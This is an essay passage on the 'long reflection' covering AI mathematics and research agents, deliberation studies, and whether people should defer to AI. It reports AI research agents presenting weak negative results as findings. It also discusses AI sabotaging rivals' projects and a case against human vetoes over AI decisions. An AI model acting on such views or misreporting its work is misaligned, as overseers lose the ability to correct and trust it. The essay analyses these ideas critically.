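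But AI systems, like people with the same schooling, can agree and still be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding AI judges can make a panel more likely to accept wrong answers when the judges share blind spots. For example, if each judge independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument, a majority of five will accept it 84 per cent of the time. AI systems that learn from the same human writing could easily have this problem with ethics, because they would all inherit the moral errors of their age.

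Shulman's plan depends less on what graders like, because its first tests use real answers. But it still assumes that methods that work in fields where answers can be checked also work elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to doubt this, which is that someone may need the right moral intuitions to begin with, and skill in physics would not supply them. For example, an excellent reasoner who starts with Aristotle's beliefs about slavery might only become more consistent about them.

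Adelstein places current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates, though this is only one person's impression. Recent work in mathematics and AI research gives firmer evidence about what happens when answers become harder to check.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They covered 372 groups of results, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that they ranged across algebra, geometry, number theory and logic. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's commercial system.

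This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up difficult thinking. For mathematics, it is now hard to maintain the view of one reader of *For A Deep Reflection* that AI is not good at genuinely creative thought, and that any reflection would therefore have to proceed at human speed. The manuscripts still need a good deal of checking, though.

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day or so because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he worries about the proofs without a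 Lean version and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Human checking is much slower. Mathematicians typically take months or years to accept a major result. If experts needed a month to check each of the 372 groups, they would spend 31 working years on results that took the model about 1,100 hours. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. But OpenAI needed only 17 hours to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof, which its agents had produced in 88 hours.

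Even that example may overstate how much AI shortened the work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. If the mathematicians are right, the 88-hour figure leaves out much of the human thinking behind the proof.

A correct proof may also teach people little. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that people solve such problems mainly to develop understanding. He thought a solution that an AI system reached in private, with enormous computing power, would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag is more flexible, and thinks a proof improves human understanding if readers gain methods they can reuse. There were early signs of this. One paper, posted the day after OpenAI's announcement, used a language model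 to study the Lean version of the proof and prove a further result. Another explained part of the proof more accessibly.

Understanding matters even more in ethics than in mathematics if people are to keep the final judgement. They could use a theorem without knowing why it is true, but they would find it hard to endorse a plan for the galaxy because of an argument nobody could follow.

Lean would help less with moral arguments, because it can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but moral disagreements are often about the premises. It could confirm, for instance, that totalism recommends creating a trillion barely happy people, without settling whether totalism is true. Failed attempts would also be harder to spot than in mathematics, since a model that can't answer a moral question can still write a plausible essay, whereas Lean can reject a failed proof.

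### Research that depends on judgement

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and moral philosophy. Researchers can test their claims by experiment, but they need judgement to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do such research by giving them the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

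They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as important findings. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

Both agents would probably have failed even with more resources, since each finished with more than half its model budget unspent. In about fifteen rounds of review, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it mixed fatal faults with minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

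Kirgis and colleagues see signs here that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would help plans that rely on AI to grade AI's work. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The study is also very small. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

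The result is some evidence against Shulman's hope that skill in checkable fields carries over to other fields. These agents could debug a computer cluster, where failure is obvious, but could not tell when a research question was worth another week. The result doesn't refute this hope, which concerns superintelligent systems selected for how well they reason.

Evidence that extra computation keeps helping comes mostly from tasks with clear tests of success. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents solve more problems as their computing budgets rise, but it has tested this only in cybersecurity and software engineering. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, notes that in many published results, each tenfold increase in spending raises the score by about the same amount.

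If returns are log-linear, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of improvement, so exponential growth produces only steady progress. If AI research effort grows 5-fold a year and the systems themselves get no better, each tenfold increase takes 17 months, and a thousandfold increase yields only three such gains. Better models can improve results further, and METR sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. How much AI shortens the reflection may therefore depend more on how good the systems become at ethics than on how many systems people can run.

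Philosophers could test AI with the method of Kirgis and colleagues, giving it the question from an unpublished ethics paper and grading its answer. A good grade would show that the AI meets the standards of today's philosophers, but those standards may contain the mistakes that a long reflection is supposed to correct.

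## What studies of longer deliberation have found

Researchers can measure whether people change their minds when they deliberate, how long the changes last, and whether irrelevant details sway their answers. They can't directly measure k, the learning rate in the timing models, for moral questions.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, called America in One Room, was a Deliberative Poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public before and after a structured discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants received balanced briefing papers, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed.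 Each issue came up in both group and panel sessions, which lasted 90 minutes each, so an issue with one of each got three hours. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions but did not take part.

Before the weekend, 26 of the 47 policy proposals sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. By Sunday, the parties' average views had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and support for a programme that protects people who came to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. The control group hardly changed. But the parties ended up no closer on a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy.

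Fishkin and colleagues also report that in earlier Deliberative Polls that separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their views little or not at all. If that holds for moral questions, AI systems could not speed up reflection much just by sending people better arguments to read.

Most of the changes in Dallas did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). The table gives the participants' average scores on the 26 divisive proposals, where 0 is the most liberal position and 10 is the most conservative.

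| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

By then, about 70 per cent of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had about 85 per cent of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Views on health care had barely reverted. But *Can deliberation have lasting effects* reports that the long-term effects on policy views seem to disappear after accounting for changes in the control group's views over the same months.

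This doesn't trouble Fishkin's team much, because they hold a Deliberative Poll to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. They expect views to drift back as memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. That is a fair defence for a question like this year's tax policy, which a later government can change, but it is less reassuring for an irreversible decision. If the participants had been able to fix immigration policy forever on that Sunday, many would probably have disagreed with their own choice by the following summer. One safeguard would be to ask the same people again after several months and act only if their answer held.

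The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on behaviour. A year later, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points, compared with 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think that deliberation made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. The team checked whether the gap arose because different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, and found no sign of it. A 24-point difference after one weekend is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. A successful replication would suggest that people may keep paying attention to politics even after they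 have dropped the conclusions they reached.

### Five weekends in Ireland

The Irish Citizens' Assembly spent much longer on a single moral question. Its 99 randomly selected members had to advise on the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 clause that effectively wrote an abortion ban into the constitution. *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) reports that the members spent nine and a half days on it, over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from legal, medical and ethical experts, advocacy groups and women who gave personal testimony, and talked at tables of seven or eight with a trained facilitator.

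The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly finally voted 79 to 12 against keeping the constitutional amendment on abortion in full. In a second ballot, they voted to replace it with a clause that lets parliament make the law, by 51 to 38 according to The Irish Post. In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

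Most of the members seem to have wanted reform before they had deliberated much, so their nine and a half days of deliberation may not explain why they reached the decision the country would make a year later. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, found that at the start of the third weekend 62 per cent already favoured change and only 9 per cent opposed it, compared with 23 per cent opposed in a national poll at about the same time. The researchers suspect that opponents of abortion were less willing to join because they felt out of step with public opinion. By the end of the fifth weekend, the members had become slightly more liberal on average, mainly because undecided people had made up their minds. The shift was statistically significant among the 74 members who answered both times, but Farrell and colleagues call it marginal.

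The researchers may have missed earlier changes in members' views on abortion, since the organisers did not let them ask about it until the third weekend. From the beginning, though, they could ask whether the constitution in general needed changing, and answers to that question correlate with views on abortion. In the first week, members' average agreement that it did was 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.40 in the national survey, so the assembly probably leaned towards reform from the start. The membership also changed over the five weekends, as some members left and 24 new ones joined.

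The match with the referendum is weak evidence that the deliberation improved anyone's judgement. Support for reform averaged about 65 per cent in polls before the vote, so an ordinary survey would have predicted the result just as well. A referendum also cannot settle whether a moral conclusion is correct. The assembly did influence events, because parliament called the referendum on its advice. Voters who knew more about the assembly's work were also more likely to vote for repeal, though they may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

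There is better evidence that the members came to understand the issue well. Suiter, Farrell and colleagues, in *Measuring epistemic deliberation on polarized issues*, compared the assembly's discussions with those of a parliamentary committee and found that assembly members had a more complex grasp of the subject, while politicians and experts at the committee adjusted what they said to suit political conflict. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion*, found that members became more satisfied over time with their chance to take part in the conversation, particularly the minority who opposed abortion. Extra weekends may therefore help a minority speak up, which is valuable if they have noticed something the majority has missed.

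The assembly divided its time unevenly among its five topics, spending four days on climate change and one on fixed-term parliaments. Comparing the topics can't show what extra time achieves, because their difficulty and political importance affected how long the members spent on each. Farrell and colleagues thought climate change needed more than four days and blamed budgets and political priorities for the limit. A proper test would give randomly chosen groups one, five or twenty weekends on the same question, then compare how well they understood it and how stable their conclusions were a year later.

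### When discussion makes people more extreme

Some groups become more extreme by talking. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups made up of people from the same city, they discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

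Sunstein calls this pattern the law of group polarisation and gives two causes. One is that the group hears more arguments for the view most members already hold. Suppose seven people in a group of ten lean one way and three lean the other, and each knows one argument that nobody else has thought of. Everyone will hear seven arguments for the majority's view and three against it, so even a fair-minded listener is likely to move towards the majority. The other cause is that people compare themselves with those around them and adjust their views to win acceptance.

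The Dallas organisers tried to remove both causes. They mixed the parties, supplied arguments for each side, told moderators to hide their own opinions and asked for final views only in confidential questionnaires. The Irish assembly also had balanced materials and a secret ballot, but few of its members began as opponents of reform. The members then moved towards the majority's position, as Sunstein would predict. Farrell and colleagues say they lack the data to tell whether the majority's dominance caused this or deliberation tends to make people more liberal anyway.

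Like-minded groups do not always polarise. Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues held a deliberation about immigration in Finland and, according to Farrell and colleagues, found no systematic polarisation even in groups whose members started on the same side. People who had opposed immigration became more permissive. How a discussion is run may therefore matter as much as who takes part.

These results bear on Christiano's suggestion that rivals could deliberate separately while AI systems compete on their behalf. If Alice and Bob each spent decades talking only to people who already agreed with them, they might grow further apart, as the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs did. A longer deliberation would then make a settlement harder. Nobody has watched a divided society for long enough to know whether such a gap keeps growing or stops once each side runs out of new arguments.

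### Whether experts' judgements are steadier

Some of the moral errors people make on their own can be measured without knowing the right answer. If someone judges an action differently because of the order in which two stories appear, something irrelevant has influenced the judgement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether philosophers are less prone to this than other academics. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

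Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In others, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker off a footbridge into its path, or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Each participant rated diverting the boxcar and one of the other actions, in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that people were more likely to judge diverting and pushing as equally good or bad if they read about pushing first.

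A second set of questions tested the effect of wording. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another would have a one in four chance of saving everyone. The first programme can also be described as letting 600 people die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants in a study of philosophers and other academics to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case. These participants then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and could take as long as they liked. The order and wording of the cases still substantially affected the philosophers' answers, and the philosophers did no better than the other academics. The instruction to reflect did not reduce these effects.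 The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the puzzles, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on these very issues. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later research has confirmed the findings.

Fifteen seconds is a very weak test of reflection. Comparing philosophers with other academics is a better test, since 94 per cent of the philosophers had doctorates and most were at least in their mid-forties. If long study removed this kind of error, specialists should have shown less of it. For these two biases, the study found no sign that years of training produce a learning rate above zero. But it only recorded answers to a questionnaire, whereas philosophers normally publish their arguments and revise them when critics object, a process that a long reflection would also include.

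Philosophers are better at some other kinds of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on mathematical puzzles with a tempting but wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did. Training may therefore improve how people reason from their intuitions without making the intuitions more reliable.

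In the researchers' earlier study, the order of the cases even affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This is a small example of the path dependence that worried Carlsmith. Thinking for longer would not necessarily undo the effect, because people who have adopted a principle may use it to judge the next case.

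### Eleven years of philosophers' opinions

The PhilPapers surveys give a rough idea of how fast opinion changes across a whole profession. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked fellow philosophers about the field's main disputes in 2009 and again in 2020. The first survey received replies from 931 philosophers at leading departments, and the second from 1,785 in a broader group.

| Question | 2009 | 2020 |
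|---|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Accept or lean towards moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Would divert the runaway trolley | 68% | 63% |
| Would not divert it | 8% | 13% |

Support for moral realism rose by six percentage points in eleven years. At that rate, it would reach 95 per cent in about 60 years. The majority view on the trolley problem lost five points, which moved opinion further from consensus. On the central question of which moral theory is right, no theory had majority support in either year.

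Even these small changes may not reflect people changing their minds. The second survey covered a wider range of departments, and in the eleven years between the surveys some philosophers retired and others joined the profession. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings suggest that differences of a few points could also come from how a survey presents its questions.

In the surveys, a decade of full-time work by thousands of people moved opinion very little, which someone could cite as evidence that moral progress will take centuries. But philosophers are not trying to reach agreement, and they gain more credit for raising a new objection than for conceding an old one. A survey of broad positions would also miss progress on the details. Slow convergence does not imply slow learning either, because philosophers might be learning a great deal about why each theory fails while remaining just as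 divided over which to accept.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

AI can also help people deliberate with each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents those with the highest predicted ranking across the group. Members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

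The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. People often changed their views afterwards, and groups tended to converge. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

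These groups converged even though their members never talked to each other directly. This suggests that people may not always need long conversations, as long as they can respond to a fair summary of what others think. That is in some tension with the finding from Deliberative Polls that information alone changes few minds, though a statement built from the group's own opinions differs from a briefing paper.

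The Habermas Machine is designed to produce statements that people in a group will endorse, based on the opinions they already hold. If everyone in the group shares the same moral error, it is not designed to point this out. A group of slave owners could use it to write a clear and balanced statement of their views on slavery. Such agreement could still help a society settle a dispute peacefully at the end of a long reflection.

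AI could also let far more people take part. The Dallas weekend needed about 40 small groups, each with a trained moderator. A hundred million voters in groups of the same size would need nearly eight million moderators. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues examine whether automated deliberation could spread the benefits beyond small samples and lead people to vote on their considered judgements.

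### From days to permanent decisions

The studies follow the same individuals for a year or so at most, so they cannot show whether people would keep learning for centuries. Ten thousand years of deliberation would be almost 400,000 times as long as the Irish assembly spent on abortion. If a weekend of deliberation moves people by one point on a scale, a thousand weekends will not move them by a thousand points, and might not move them any further than the first weekend did.

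Participants in these studies also faced choices that others could revisit. Irish voters wrote the Eighth Amendment into their constitution in 1983 and removed it 35 years later, after public opinion had changed. The participants in Dallas had no power to make decisions. People might deliberate more carefully if their choice were permanent. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whom Fishkin and colleagues cite, concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify a judgement or expect it to affect someone's life. But a permanent decision would also give each side a much stronger reason to manipulate the discussion. The organisers in Dallas could keep their briefing papers balanced partly because so little depended on the result.

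## Whether AI should advise or decide

The people who deliberated in Dallas and Ireland heard from experts and then made up their own minds. People who reflect with AI could likewise take its advice and decide for themselves, or they could defer to it or hand the decisions over to it. AI may think much faster than people change their minds, so this choice could determine whether the reflection takes years or centuries.

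### From obedient tools to moral agents

In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill described a range of possible AI systems. At one end is a system like a hammer, which its owner can use on a nail or on somebody's head. At the other is a system with its own goals, which helps people only if they pay it or it happens to want to. Most proposals lie between these extremes.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) treats AI much like a tool. It predicts that, for commercial and cultural reasons, obedient systems will make up most of the world's intelligence in the first years or decades of AGI, even if some people experiment with AI that acts as an independent moral agent, so people would still have to decide what is right.

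MacAskill thinks AI should do more than obey. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he distinguished between getting AI to follow instructions, getting it to serve what a society wants, and working out what is right. He pointed out that a few hundred years ago, people who asked what society wanted would have meant what white men wanted. An AI that served those wishes perfectly would have helped them keep slaves.

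Under his advisory model, people would keep the final judgement, and AI would supply moral arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience for people to learn from. Any transfer of authority to AI would be gradual, perhaps taking a very long time, because he considered an outright handover reckless.

By 2026, he expected people to hand over more and more decisions anyway as they came to trust their AI advisers. He told Wiblin that these advisers should encourage people to reflect on their values and consider others, without promoting one moral view. But if people rarely question an adviser, it is in effect deciding for them, even if they keep the formal authority.

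Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety, has outlined a plan in which developers would build AI that can replace people at intellectual work and that people can safely defer to, before anyone builds anything far more capable. He assumes this would take 5 to 10 years after AGI arrives. The developers would try to get that time by persuading the American government to stop everyone from building wildly superintelligent AI for a while. The trusted systems would need enough wisdom to advise on what to do about AI, but would not need to know what humanity would value after ideal reflection. They could ask people questions when necessary.

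Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* works out a similar idea in more detail. AI would do virtually all the work of making its successors safe, handling outside threats and choosing a strategy. People would keep control of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. The systems would also have to remain corrigible, meaning they let people correct them.

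This plan depends on a self-reinforcing process in which trustworthy systems build still more trustworthy successors. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to start. It guesses that after a good start, the systems would have more than a 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a small lead, such as one month, over other dangers.

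Even so, people who deferred to AI on safety would also be handing it some questions of value. Redwood Research mentions that AI could gain time by coordinating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them. A system that sabotaged another country's AI project would already influence who holds power during the reflection. This is Stocker's circularity again, with AI making the early political decisions.

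### The case for handing over most high-stakes decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and that this AI should revise its own values through careful philosophy. Someone could accept the first claim without the second and favour a handover to AI with roughly today's human values. Bentham's Bulldog fears that such a handover would lock in today's moral errors.

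His case rests on virtue, competence and speed. He thinks developers could deliberately give AI more honesty and compassion than evolution gave people, and sees no obvious limit to this. He thinks current models are already kinder and more reflective than people. That is only an impression, and a model can learn to sound kind without being reliable when much is at stake. He agrees that no current model is coherent enough to be president.

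The argument from competence is that many future decisions will be hard even apart from ethics. For example, people might have to divide up the resources of space without wasting most of them on competition, or protect a civilisation of many galaxies from a small group with a very dangerous weapon. Some threats might also require a response faster than any person can decide.

He also thinks that muddling through would lose nearly all the value the future could have. He guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world with no moral direction would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On those figures, a 2 per cent chance of the best world and a 98 per cent chance of nothing would be better than getting the undirected world for certain. He does not recommend such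 a gamble, and the comparison depends heavily on two guesses that nobody can check.

He sets six conditions that AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What people should see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, from its behaviour when it could misbehave or from study of its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, some views that people don't hold, and a willingness to change its mind |
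| No lock-in | Values that can change in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and vastly more than people have before it makes most of them |
| Testing | Good results on smaller decisions, such as running a company, then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI |

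These conditions are sensible, but they are hard to meet together. People can test only the values an AI system has now, but the rule against lock-in requires that those values can change. If the system ran a company well for ten years, people would still know little about what it would want after a thousand years' worth of philosophy. They could also judge its management by the company's profits and customers, but they couldn't judge a theory of population ethics that way.

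Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the handover might be more acceptable if people kept the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, and nobody could reach the distant resources for a very long time anyway.

If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies has about 100 billion stars, a division that left people only the solar system would give them one star in 2 billion trillion. Many of them might not mind, but the division would give nothing to people who care what happens elsewhere. Most people might be horrified if the AI filled space with a vast population whose lives were barely worth living, which could be the best outcome under totalism. The division would also be an irreversible decision.

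### Whether people would follow unwelcome advice

MacAskill's alternative is for AI to find the arguments and for people to act on them. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people mostly wouldn't act, because those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change their behaviour. He thinks that if a superintelligent system told people that wild animal suffering was enormously important, most of them would not care much.

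He adds that people readily correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors left for AI to point out will tend to be those they most want to keep. If so, AI advice will have the least effect on the errors people most need help correcting.

There is some historical evidence that people ignore unwelcome moral conclusions at first, but also that they may accept them over generations. In 2018 MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that ethical reflection had helped break down support for slavery and the subjugation of women, both of which had powerful defenders. He also estimated that Peter Singer's arguments about distant strangers and animals had changed the beliefs and actions of tens of thousands of people, which is a large effect for one philosopher but a tiny share of humanity.

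The claim also creates a problem for the handover, because people who would reject the AI's advice have little reason to give it the power to act on that advice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the future to descendants whose values will differ from theirs. He also suggests that rival groups might agree to let AI decide because each expects it to prove them right. But a group that learned it would lose would have a strong reason to withdraw, so the deal would have to bind everyone before they knew what the AI would do.

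He also opposes letting people overrule an AI that is better at deciding, and compares this to giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But people who block a plan for distant galaxies can reconsider it later, while a chess player has to move before time runs out. Suppose 5 per cent of the AI's plans would be disastrous, and people would block half of those and a tenth of the good ones. The veto would then lower the share of plans that end in disaster from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

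The harm a veto does depends on what happens to the good plans that people block. If people approve those plans after ten more years of discussion, the delay reduces the future's value by about ten parts in a billion, using Christiano's figure. If they never approve them, the share of plans that succeed falls from 95 to 85.5 per cent. The veto is therefore clearly worth having if people eventually accept good advice, and could do more harm than good if they never do. It is also dangerous in an emergency that leaves no time for discussion, but there is time to discuss settling other galaxies.

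### Self-government and control of the machines

Many people would object to handing decisions over to AI even if it decided well, just as they would object to a benevolent dictator. Bentham's Bulldog answers that democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. He points out that societies don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should choose which treatments to develop.

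His other reply concerns digital minds, AI systems that are conscious and have interests of their own. He expects them to vastly outnumber humans, so excluding them from politics would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. If they had political rights, they would soon make nearly all the decisions, and ordinary liberal principles would have led to the handover.

This argument assumes that digital minds are possible and that people will create them in huge numbers. Accepting it would also let their makers manufacture political power, since a company that ran ten billion copies of one system could outvote every living person. People could avoid this by protecting digital minds from cruelty without giving each copy a vote, or by deciding how many to create only after a long reflection, which should include that question.

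If people handed decisions over to AI, whoever controlled it could abuse that power on a much larger scale than any ordinary officeholder could. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting, and that total power would remove the disagreement between equals that helps people improve their values. Making AI obedient does not solve this problem, because an obedient AI would also obey a tyrant.

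Bentham's Bulldog proposes having an international project build the AI, or having governments act only on plans that the leading companies' models all support, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. MacAskill likewise prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country, because the members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If five countries each had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 1 in 3,000. The real risk would be higher, because political trends spread between countries and a conspiracy might need to corrupt only a few developers.

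Honest developers could also fix the answer in advance without meaning to. A company that trained an AI in 1700 and marked down any answer that seemed morally bizarre would probably have taught it to defend slavery. Forethought's interview with Bentham's Bulldog discusses how developers who select against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre. If they did not select against them at all, they might keep real errors. They would need a way to tell a moral discovery from a mistake, which is the difficulty Dai raised about philosophical competence.

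A company can at least leave the question open in its instructions. Anthropic says in its guidelines for its Claude models, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, that it hopes Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow towards, or, if there is no such consensus, the document's own ideals as refined by reflection. How open the question stays in practice still depends on which answers the developers reward.

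A legal right to take back control might limit the damage from these failures. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. He also makes a fair case that waiting, which keeps power in human hands, carries its own risk, because people have often locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

The two risks still differ because people who keep power can give it up later, while people who have given it to a far more capable system can recover it only if that system cooperates. The legal right to take power back would therefore be weakest if the AI turned out to be untrustworthy, which is when people would need it most. That right would be more useful while AI was still weak enough for people to enforce it.

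### Whether moral deference differs from deference about facts

A patient can reasonably believe a doctor who says she has a tumour without reading the scan herself. Philosophers who study moral testimony, which means accepting moral claims on someone else's word, ask whether people can treat moral advice the same way. Robert Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions. Someone who gives up steak only because of the app's answer seems to be missing something, even if the answer is right. Howell thinks the problem is in her character, because she can accept the answer without the feelings and habits that a good person would have.

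In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but comes to believe that eating it is wrong because a reliable friend says so. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she may not be able to explain why or work out what follows for leather or eggs. Hills argues that she lacks moral understanding. If the long reflection is partly meant to produce this kind of understanding, people could receive every correct answer from AI and still not have finished reflecting.

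In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) considers a man who has to decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend judges such questions better than he does. Enoch argues that if the man insists on using his own judgement, he exposes other people to a greater risk of serious wrong for the sake of his own understanding. This argument is stronger when a mistake would harm more people, so it is especially strong for decisions about whole galaxies.

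But Enoch's argument works only if the man knows that his friend is more reliable. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) explains why that is hard to establish. People cannot test a moral adviser as they can a weather forecaster. If they judge the adviser by how often it agrees with them, they will distrust it on exactly the questions where they are wrong. This difficulty affects human advisers too, but trusting the wrong friend rarely commits all of humanity to a decision.

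Much moral advice depends on facts. How people should treat fish, for example, depends partly on whether fish feel pain, which is a factual question, and partly on how much that pain should count, which is a moral one. People could defer to AI on the factual question and decide the moral one themselves. Some of history's worst errors, such as Aristotle's defence of slavery, rested partly on false factual beliefs, so this limited deference could prevent a good deal of error without handing moral judgement over to AI.

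Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same reasoning covers purely moral advice. If someone would refuse a drink on learning that it contained poison, she has a reason to refuse it now. Likewise, he says, people have a reason to pursue whatever they would care about after ideal reflection. But learning about the poison helps the drinker stay alive, which she already wants. Moral reflection might change what she wants, as the novel did to the altruist in Carlsmith's example, and she may see no reason to pursue now what she would want afterward.

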